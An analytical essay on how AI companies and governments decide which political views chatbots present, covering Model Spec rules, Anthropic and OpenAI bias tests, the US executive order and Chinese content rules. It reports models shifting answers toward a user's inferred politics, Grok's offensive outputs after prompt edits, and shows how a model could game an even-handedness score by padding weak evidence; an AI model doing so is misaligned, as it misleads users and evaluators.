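On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own choices. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version keeps the commitment to objectivity and the rule that a user or developer must explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint. The model may not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI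 model guidelines* adds that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

A new example applies the rule to a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The model should report what supporters and critics say about the decision, as it would for anyone else. This addresses the problem that Global Witness found in Grok, whose answers changed with the user's profile. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. That objection applies here. The supporters' and critics' descriptions of the decision are both compatible with the facts, so the example gives no guidance for disputes in which one side has the facts wrong.

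### What the undefined phrases leave to others

xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. In 2025 the prompt for Grok 4 told it to search, on controversial questions, for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. An oil company is a stakeholder in climate policy. Its views belong in an answer about a carbon tax, but they are no reason to reopen the question of what is warming the planet, and the instruction doesn't separate the two.

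When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model should be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. Meta gave no test for whether an issue is contentious, and "both" implies that there are only two sides, although the sample reply on vaccine mandates had to cover three.

| Rule | When the model should give several views | What remains undecided |
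|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 post | No "empirical or moral consensus" exists | Consensus among which people |
| Anthropic, constitution | Reasonable, informed people disagree over values or ambiguous evidence | Who is reasonable |
| OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025 | There are "significant views", with space for each by acceptance and evidence | Whose acceptance counts, and what to do if it conflicts with the evidence |
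| OpenAI, definition of bias | "Multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" | What makes a viewpoint legitimate |
| xAI, prompt for Grok 4 | A controversial question requires a search | Who is a stakeholder |
| Meta, statement on Llama 4 | The issue is contentious | How much dispute is enough |

Vague wording is sometimes acceptable. Judges apply the word "reasonable" every day, and its meaning becomes clearer as they decide cases that other people can read and appeal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs rulings to settle messy cases. The Model Spec's examples serve as those rulings and set the boundary more precisely than its general phrases do.

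In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply begins "Absolutely!" The rejected reply adds that the day invites criticism of the nation's history, especially its treatment of marginalised groups. OpenAI's choice is defensible, because the user seems to want reassurance. But many Americans hold the view that OpenAI removed, and OpenAI removed it through an example, without stating any principle that would exclude it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes this example among others after calling the February 2025 version "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral".

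Business customers can also switch off some of these rules. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for instance in a debate practice app, and its standards for political topics don't bind companies that build their own products on Claude. OpenAI allows similar changes, but promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Someone using another company's app may therefore find that a familiar model follows different rules, and the app may not show them the instructions that changed those rules.

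### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests even-handedness by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, and identifying research that supports a position.

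An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rates each pair in three ways:

- *Even-handedness* is high if both requests get helpful replies with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- *Opposing perspectives* measures whether a reply acknowledges counterarguments, for example with an "although" or a "however".
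- *Refusals* measures how often the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of replies, compared with 35 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 34 per cent for Grok 4.

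The comparison has a flaw that favours Claude. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its public app, which tells Claude to follow the even-handed behaviours described in the post, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect missing instructions, although Gemini scored highest without them.

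Using Claude to grade Claude is also a concern. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the replies, and the two graders agreed on the even-handedness of a pair 92 per cent of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed only 85 per cent of the time. The automated graders are consistent, but two models trained on much of the same text could make the same mistake about what counts as fair.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, or in which one side's case was noticeably better argued or supported. Claude marked these pairs down. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how much weight a grader gives to equal substance. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated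 political and social topics in its own tests, while the model refused 9 per cent of Anthropic's prompts, which include requests for essays and jokes.

All of these models now have successors, and the test covers mainly American politics and single replies, so the ranking is weak evidence about current chatbots. The method remains more useful than the ranking, because Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

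### When equal evidence is the wrong target

Anthropic's measure of even-handedness could reward false balance. If one side has much better evidence, an honest model's replies for the two sides will be unequal, and a grader looking for similar strength of evidence may give the pair a lower score.

Suppose a grader rated the evidence in each reply from 0 to 10 and scored the pair by the formula

E = 1 − |s₁ − s₂|/10,

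where s₁ and s₂ are the two ratings. Anthropic's grader works from a written description and has no such formula, but the arithmetic makes the incentive clear. One request asks for the research showing that vaccines don't cause autism, and the other asks for the research showing that they do. The ratings are invented.

| Pair of replies | Evidence against a link (s₁) | Evidence for a link (s₂) | E |
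|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weak case padded with retracted and irrelevant studies | 9 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Little evidence given for either side | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The honest pair scores worst, and a model could improve its score by overstating the evidence for the false claim or withholding good evidence for the true one.

Anthropic chose politically contentious topics, and on many of them both sides can produce respectable evidence. Most of its tasks also ask the model to argue a case, and someone who requests a persuasive essay knows that it will be one-sided. The danger of false balance is greatest for requests such as "what research backs up" a position, because even ordinary political disputes contain factual claims with lopsided evidence. Most American studies find that immigrants are less likely to go to prison than people born in the country, so a model asked for research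 on each side of that claim should not find equal amounts, even if the imbalance is unwelcome to conservatives. An honest pair of replies would also be unequal, and unwelcome to progressives, on the claim that rent control has increased the supply of good affordable housing, which economists overwhelmingly doubt.

A developer could deal with this by adding pairs on settled factual questions and giving credit only if the replies differ as much as the evidence does. A separate accuracy check would also help, because a model could then lose marks for the padding in the table. Anthropic tells Claude to stay accurate, but its even-handedness score doesn't measure whether Claude is accurate.

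The choice of pairs also sets a boundary on which views count. Each pair has two sides, usually those of the main American parties, and the score measures only whether a model treats those sides alike. A model could therefore score 100 per cent while ignoring every reasonable position that neither party holds.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test uses about 500 questions, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The strongly worded liberal question is why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the strongly worded conservative one describes an invasion. The other two versions are milder and fall in between.

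A version of GPT-5 grades each reply on five kinds of bias:

1. Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond any disagreement about facts.
2. Amplifying the user's political stance.
3. Expressing political opinions as the model's own.
4. Covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist.
5. Refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The scale runs from 0, for no bias, to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, with liberal ones producing more than conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to guide the grading didn't score zero under its strict instructions.

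OpenAI's design handles unequal evidence better than Anthropic's because it doesn't compare replies to opposite requests, allows factual disagreement with the user, and requires several views only if they are legitimate. A reply that rejected the vaccine claim should therefore lose no points. But the result depends on whether the grader correctly identifies which views are legitimate, and OpenAI supplied both the grader and the model answers that give it examples of objectivity. If OpenAI misjudges which views are legitimate, ChatGPT can score well by making the same mistake.

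OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. OpenAI points out that most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of bias in political conversations. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all replies would be 1 per cent of the political ones. The test also leaves out web search, which may bring in unbalanced sources.

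*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader set of tests, which OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the whole Model Spec. OpenAI interprets the results as a broad improvement from one generation of models to the next, and attributes a small part of the gain to judging old models by new rules. The tests use only a few examples for each rule, so they are a limited check on political questions in particular.

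### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, but leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

Under *truth-seeking*, a model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This is a good rule for empirical questions. It would exclude the vaccine claim and include both explanations of the origin of COVID-19. But someone has to decide which information is reliable, and a federal official might well decide that the CDC's page is.

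*Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The examples that prompted the order include an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers and a chatbot that wouldn't approve of misgendering someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These were real failures, and people don't have to be conservative to object to them. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes nearly the same nuclear question and requires the model to answer "Yes".

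The order's definition of neutrality is one-sided. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are partly subjects of empirical research. For a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to report this result if a user asks about discrimination in hiring. People dispute whether "systemic racism" is a fair name for it, and a good answer would explain why. A cautious company might instead avoid the subject, because it can't tell whether an official will see the explanation as analysis or dogma.

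In guidance dated 11 December 2025, the White House's budget office told agencies how to apply the order. The guidance kept the order's wording for both principles and set no numerical test of neutrality. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and make compliance a condition of payment. They must also obtain basic documents from the seller, such as its policy on acceptable use, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. If they need more, they can ask about training, system prompts and tests for bias, but they should avoid demanding the model itself or other sensitive technical details.

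Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts on behalf of other agencies, proposed a standard clause containing the two principles. The clause would turn a phrase from a presidential order into a contract term that a company could break, though no one had specified which answers would break it.

The order's influence on ordinary chatbots is hard to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, and neither mentions it. Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025. That month, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* committed its models to discussing sensitive topics without promoting an agenda. But maintaining a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to give everyone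 the version the government will accept.

### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, regulate what chatbots may say to the public, regardless of who buys them. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid false and harmful information. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

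A technical standard from 2024 turns these rules into a test. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. At least 500 more questions, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, are ones the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them.

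The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by having the model avoid politics altogether. The model has to discuss the political system and give answers acceptable to the state. Chinese chatbots typically state, for instance, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, so the law produces premature closure on one of the most contested questions in international politics. The law does not affect the answer to whether vaccines cause autism, because the Chinese government does not dispute the science.

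American and Chinese rules both depend on vague political phrases, but the American order restricts companies less. It covers only federal purchases and lets a company disclose its judgements instead of removing them. Companies in the United States can also sue the government, and newspapers can criticise it. A Chinese developer that wants to offer a model contradicting the government's position on Taiwan has no other market for it at home.

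### Should companies decide?

The practical argument for letting companies set these boundaries is that they can't avoid it. A model needs a default answer when a user asks about abortion, and the company trains the model. OpenAI argues that making models more intelligent won't remove the problem, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs between values are right. Written rules at least let outsiders see what the company intended and tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. Companies also compete, so a person who finds one chatbot preachy or evasive can try another, which is much easier than changing governments.

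However, competition is poor at correcting omissions. Users notice an answer that offends them, but they rarely notice when a reasonable view is missing, since they may never have heard of it. Companies also want to avoid scandals, keep large customers and stay on good terms with whoever is in power, and none of these aims reliably leads to a fair account of a controversy.

Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's reach could give it an outsized influence on society, which makes each omission more serious. The public has little say in Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves it. OpenAI collects public comments but doesn't have to follow them. Anthropic's process is less clear because the constitution doesn't specify who must approve an amendment, as thezvi points out in *Open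 Problems With Claude's Constitution*. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor objects that Anthropic addresses the document to Claude first and plays down its effects on people.

A company can also change its rules quickly. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the instruction two days later, after Grok had praised Hitler on X, though xAI blamed other instructions for the posts. The public could follow these changes only because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts two months earlier, after an unauthorised edit had led Grok to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

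Companies therefore have a good claim to set defaults, but a weak claim to be trusted if the public can't see those defaults. The more they publish, the stronger their claim to trust, though general principles are the least informative thing to publish. A list of a few hundred contested questions, with the views the model should include in each answer and the reason for leaving others out, would let critics find mistakes.

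### Should governments decide?

Unlike a company, an elected government can claim that voters chose it and can remove it. It must also decide what a chatbot should say when it is the customer. A health department that buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions has to decide what it should tell them about vaccines, just as it decides what to print in a leaflet. The American order is easiest to defend as a customer's decision of this kind. Governments can also counterbalance companies, for instance by investigating a developer that secretly favours a candidate.

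The main objection to letting a government define neutrality is that it is a party to many of the disputes people ask chatbots about, such as whether the president's tariffs are working, whether a war is justified and whom to vote for. An administration can define neutrality so that criticism of its own policies looks partisan. Elections don't solve this, because citizens need a fair account of the arguments before they vote.

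Government control also makes mistakes harder for users to get around. If Anthropic wrongly leaves a view out, a user may find it in ChatGPT or Gemini, but a law can remove it from all of them. Official positions on facts can also change with the minister in charge. By naming "DEI" as a dogma, the order sets a precedent for the next administration. A Democratic president could keep the wording of its truth-seeking principle, replace "DEI" with "climate denial" or "Christian nationalism", and require companies to adjust their models again.

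Defenders of the Chinese system would answer that a state responsible for public order is entitled to decide which ideas threaten public order. But citizens need to hear the case against a restriction to judge whether it protects them or only their rulers, and a chatbot under these rules can't make that case.

It is better for governments to require disclosure than to decide which views are reasonable. A law could require every large developer to publish its system prompts, sample answers on contested questions and bias test results, without specifying which answers are neutral. The budget office's guidance already allows agencies to request much of this information from sellers. Publishing it would make it available to citizens, including those who think the government is biased.

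## Does the boundary carry political bias?

Companies and governments that write rules for contested questions all face the accusation that they are putting their own politics into the model. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Someone has to decide which views an answer presents as reasonable.
2. There is no politically neutral way to decide.
3. Whoever decides will therefore follow their own politics.
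4. Users absorb the model's idea of what is reasonable.
5. So the boundary carries the politics of whoever drew it into the model and then into its users.

The first premise is true because any answer to a contested question includes some views and omits others. The other premises are harder to judge, and people with opposite politics rely on them.

### The charge from the right and from the left

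Conservatives who argue that the boundary is biased often start with the people who run the companies. Fox News reports that media watchdogs have noted that top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have deep ties to the Democratic Party. American academics also lean left on average, so a company that uses expert consensus to draw the boundary may adopt the experts' politics along with their findings.

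Political bias is a serious worry on questions that mix facts with value judgements. When public health officials recommended closing schools during the pandemic, they combined an estimate of how the virus spread with a judgement about how much lost schooling was acceptable, and epidemiologists have no special authority on that judgement. The worry is much weaker for the claim that vaccines cause autism, because the evidence against it comes from health records in several countries and doesn't depend on how the researchers vote.

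Critics on the left object that the window protects whatever people already accept. An answer that gives the main parties' views leaves out people neither party represents, as it would have left out abolitionists in 1844. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even taking no position favours the side that is already stronger. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a more immediate fear among liberals that technology executives are courting the Trump administration and may adjust their products to please it.

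A model could have both faults, favouring Democrats where the parties disagree and ignoring everyone outside the two parties. But fixing one could make the other worse. Giving public opinion more weight relative to expert opinion would address part of the conservative complaint, but it would also push unpopular minority views further outside the range treated as reasonable.

### What people see when they compare answers

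Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) describes how Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. About 10,000 Americans then compared anonymous answers in pairs and judged their partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements, or about 18 per person.

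On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did so for seven of the eight. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's. The second strongest was for the models of xAI, whose owner promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

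The Democrats' judgements are the most persuasive evidence here, since they had no partisan reason to complain. Readers were reacting to answers like one from an Alibaba model, which said the death penalty should end because it gives people no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, both of which an Overton-window answer would have included.

The three researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they were measuring how users perceive models, not what companies intend. Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as slanted or an incorrect one as neutral. Most of the questions were about competing values, so people probably weren't mistaking plain facts for slant, but we also can't tell from the study how they would judge a flat statement that vaccines don't cause autism.

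In June 2026, The Washington Post repeated the exercise on newer models, with a reporter judging the answers instead of the 10,000 readers (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer Westwood's questions in at most 30 words, and the reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* gives the full breakdown of results for four of the six models.

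| Model | Left only | Both | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words is very short, but Gemini's answers usually fit in two positions, so the limit doesn't fully explain the one-sidedness.

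Grok's results show that a model can have almost no slant overall and still seldom give an Overton-window answer. On a set of 30 questions, its percentages come to about 12 answers with only left-leaning positions and 10 with only right-leaning ones. Those counts are close to even, but together they make up nearly three quarters of its answers.

Gemini's score has the opposite problem. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to take new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. It said that expansion could strengthen the American economy, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Under the Post's method, this counts as balance. Someone who thinks wars of conquest are plainly wrong would call it false balance about values and credit the other models for leaving it out.

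### Are models that cover more views judged more slanted?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took 15 of their questions from Westwood's study, so they could compare how much of the range of opinion a model covered with how slanted people thought it was. Among the seven models in both studies, those that covered more viewpoints tended to be judged more slanted, and the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini, which covered the most, had the second-strongest perceived slant in Westwood's ranking.

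Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral even though it leaves out minority views, and that an answer that includes them can look biased by comparison. Meta's models fit this explanation. Meta said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but on these questions Llama 4 covered slightly less of the range of views (0.261 compared with 0.289).

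If the explanation is right, a company that trains its model to look neutral will narrow the range of views the model presents. But seven models are far too few to establish this. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.41 runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong negative link, no link or a moderate positive link. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance about 36 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.41 from zero at the usual 5 per cent level would take about 24 models.

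Westwood's study included 24 models, so measuring the coverage of the other 17 could settle the question. For now, the result is a good reason to measure coverage and slant separately, since a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

The second premise, that there is no neutral way to decide, would be easy to reject if developers could just train models to be truthful and accept whatever political leanings resulted. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They worked with *reward models*, which score replies during preference training so that a chatbot learns to write replies that score highly.

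"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" describes small reward models trained to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts about science, people and everyday life. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three model sizes and four collections made 12 combinations, and in 11 of them the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

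Political material in the collections is an unlikely cause, because Fulay and colleagues found very little and removed it before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared habits of wording, such as using "not" more often. This seemed to explain the result for one of the four collections but not for the others, and they left the cause open.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a left lean is a predictable result of good training and thinks that efforts to remove it do damage. In his view, a truthful model will look left-leaning because it will reject climate denial and vaccine myths, which are more common on the far right. He adds that developers train models to avoid harm and unfairness, which liberals emphasise, but do not train them to honour loyalty, authority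 or tradition, which matter more to conservatives.

Fulay and colleagues' results by topic don't fit the first part of that explanation well. If truthful models leaned left because they had learned climate science, the lean should be largest on climate change. But the coefficients in their analysis add up to a left lean of about 0.07 on climate and 0.23 on labour unions, on the reward models' own scale. The models leaned right by about 0.15 on the death penalty, and they also preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. Scientific facts don't show that unions are good or that executions are right, so the reward models had probably learned some association between the style or subject of true statements and political positions, though nobody has identified it.

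The second part of Hagendorff's explanation is more plausible, but it supports the conservative complaint. If developers chose to train for some moral concerns and not others, the resulting political lean reflects a choice about values. A commitment to avoiding harm doesn't settle whether the death penalty is right, for example, because people disagree about whether executions prevent more harm than they cause and whether a murderer deserves to be harmed.

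*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar effect of size in ordinary chatbots. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters to parties, larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. The language of the questions also changed the results, which would be strange if the models' answers reflected only facts.

### When accuracy looks like bias

Even a perfectly accurate model can look biased. Suppose researchers test a model on ten common false claims, seven popular with supporters of Party A and three with supporters of Party B. The table compares three ways the model could behave.

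| The model's behaviour | Party A's claims corrected | Party B's claims corrected | False claims corrected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every false claim | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Corrects the same number for each party | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Calls every claim "debated" | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 |

The accurate model corrects Party A's supporters more than twice as often as Party B's only because they hold more of the false beliefs on the list. They could complain about the difference, but the model applies the same rule to every false claim. Correcting three claims for each party would make the numbers equal, but it would leave four of Party A's supporters' false beliefs uncorrected, giving them worse information than Party B's supporters. Calling every claim "debated" would treat claims and parties equally but make every answer wrong.

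Equal treatment can mean applying one rule to every claim or getting equal results for each party. When one party makes more false claims than another, a model can do both only by giving up accuracy. Hagendorff is right, at least, that a model that corrects false claims will sometimes favour one side, and that making the results equal would be a mistake.

A supporter of Party A can fairly ask who chose the ten claims. If false claims in general were equally likely to be popular with either party, ten chosen at random would still split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about 34 per cent of the time. Most lists aren't random, though. Their compilers choose the subjects and decide whether "the MMR vaccine causes autism" and "mercury in vaccines causes autism" count as one claim or two. A different team could have produced a list that split 3 to 7.

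The reply shows that a score of 7 to 3 is no evidence that Party A's supporters believe more false things. But all ten corrections could still be right, so the reply gives a developer no reason to stop making them. The list matters more if the developer also uses it for training, because a model trained mostly on Party A's errors may become truly biased, catching those errors more reliably than Party B's.

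Testers can reduce this problem by asking supporters of each party to nominate claims they think the other side gets wrong, then checking all of them. They can also let people from the party that loses out judge the evidence. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues did something similar in a 2024 study of Twitter, which had suspended users of a pro-Trump hashtag far more often than users of a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump hashtag's users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality. A rule against misinformation that took no account of party could therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

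The second premise is therefore too strong. No way of drawing the boundary affects every party equally, and on value questions any criterion will favour some moral outlook. But a rule about evidence can be neutral in the sense that it applies to everyone and people who dislike its results can check it.

### Do models follow their owners' politics?

Companies can change a model's politics on purpose, as *Preventing Woke AI* and similar efforts assume. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) includes two models that developers had trained, one to be right-wing and the other left-wing, and the models' policy recommendations mostly leaned as intended. Grok is a cruder example. In July 2025 a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the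 morning. According to Brookings, the version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

However, a company's politics don't fully determine its chatbot's answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya model on "conservative principles", but in the Post's test Arya gave only left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored as liberal on both quizzes Brookings gave it.

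The lean may start before a company makes any deliberate choice. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* also found that base models, which have learned from text but have not yet had preference training, gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, though the lean was generally milder. Text from the internet, the people who rate replies and the company's instructions could all contribute, and the owner's politics affects only some of these.

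Results also depend on the test. Arya came out as the most conservative of seven chatbots on Brookings' quizzes, the opposite of its result in the Post's test. Grok moved to the right on the Political Compass Test but scored as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that the political lean of a model's answers also depends on who seems to be asking. They gave six models questions from Pew surveys of the American public and compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between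 85 and 93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat the asker as a left-leaning researcher unless told otherwise. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, with no information about that person, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Telling the models that the asker was an academic studying AI hardly changed their answers, as one would expect if they already treated the asker as a researcher.

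This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. When asked what someone wants to hear, a model may just name the answer it was already going to give. And a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three quarters of the questions has much more room to move right than left, which accounts for some of the difference between the two kinds of user. The shift itself is large and appeared in all six models.

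That shift is a problem for the third premise, which assumes that each model has one boundary, drawn by its owner. If a model guesses the user's politics and adapts, a Republican and a Democrat may get different ranges of reasonable views from the same company. Törnberg and Schimmel used multiple-choice questions, so they didn't test this directly. Researchers could easily do so by asking an open-ended question about gun control under each identity and comparing which views the answers include.

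### Do users absorb the slant?

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a chatbot and then gave their opinions. The researchers gave some participants a liberal version of the chatbot, some a conservative version and some an ordinary one, without telling them. The first of two experiments used topics the participants knew little about. According to the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*, members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its side than people who used the ordinary one.

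The slant in those experiments was deliberate, but ordinary models have a milder one. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested models in conditions closer to normal use, without instructing them to persuade anyone. Of its 935 participants, 695 discussed politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, while the rest wrote down their own thoughts. Before and after this, participants split 100 per cent between Joe Biden and Donald Trump to show which way they leaned. Biden's lead widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after the conversations.

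A four-point change could decide a close election, but the researchers measured it immediately after a conversation they had arranged, and the effect may fade as people forget the conversation. Few Americans use AI directly to help them understand politics, according to a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites, though nearly half occasionally use it for news. The experiments found that people move somewhat towards a slanted model's views, at least for a while, so "absorb" is too strong a word.

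None of the experiments isolates the effect of the boundary. A conversation can change someone's views through its tone, facts or order, as well as through the views it omits. Researchers could test the boundary by giving people two versions of an answer that differ only in whether a third position appears, and later asking them whether a sensible person could hold that position.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. A boundary can favour one side even if nobody intended it to, and it probably has some influence on users, so it makes sense to look for ways to limit the harm.

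### Getting closer to neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think perfect neutrality is impossible because even a moderate position is a position. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback.

| Approach | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | The model takes no side | Users learn nothing, and refusing one side more often is itself a bias |
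| Give related facts but no direct answer | Users learn something | A fact such as the current school budget can sound like an endorsement |
| Present all reasonable views | Users can compare and choose | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and false balance remains possible |
| Label a one-sided answer as one-sided | Users know to be careful | The answer can still influence them |
| Answer everyone alike | Nobody gets a version tailored to their politics | The common answer may be slanted |
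| Match each user's politics | The company doesn't impose its own | Users hear what they already believe |
| Publish the model's known leanings | Users can choose a suitable model | The leanings stay |
| Encourage models with different politics | No single model dominates | Contradictory answers may confuse people, and some models may mislead them |

The third approach is the Overton-window answer. The fifth and sixth contradict each other, so a developer has to choose between them. OpenAI's rule for the committed Democrat who asks about the Supreme Court follows the fifth. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested behaved more like the sixth, without the user asking them to.

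Fisher and colleagues offer a flowchart for deciding which approach suits which question. It works for undisputed matters such as where to vote, but they acknowledge that it works poorly for "Is climate change caused by human activity?" They also tested several older models on questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a direct answer was best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives 69 per cent of the time. Few people want a model to be neutral on whether people have a right not to be tortured.

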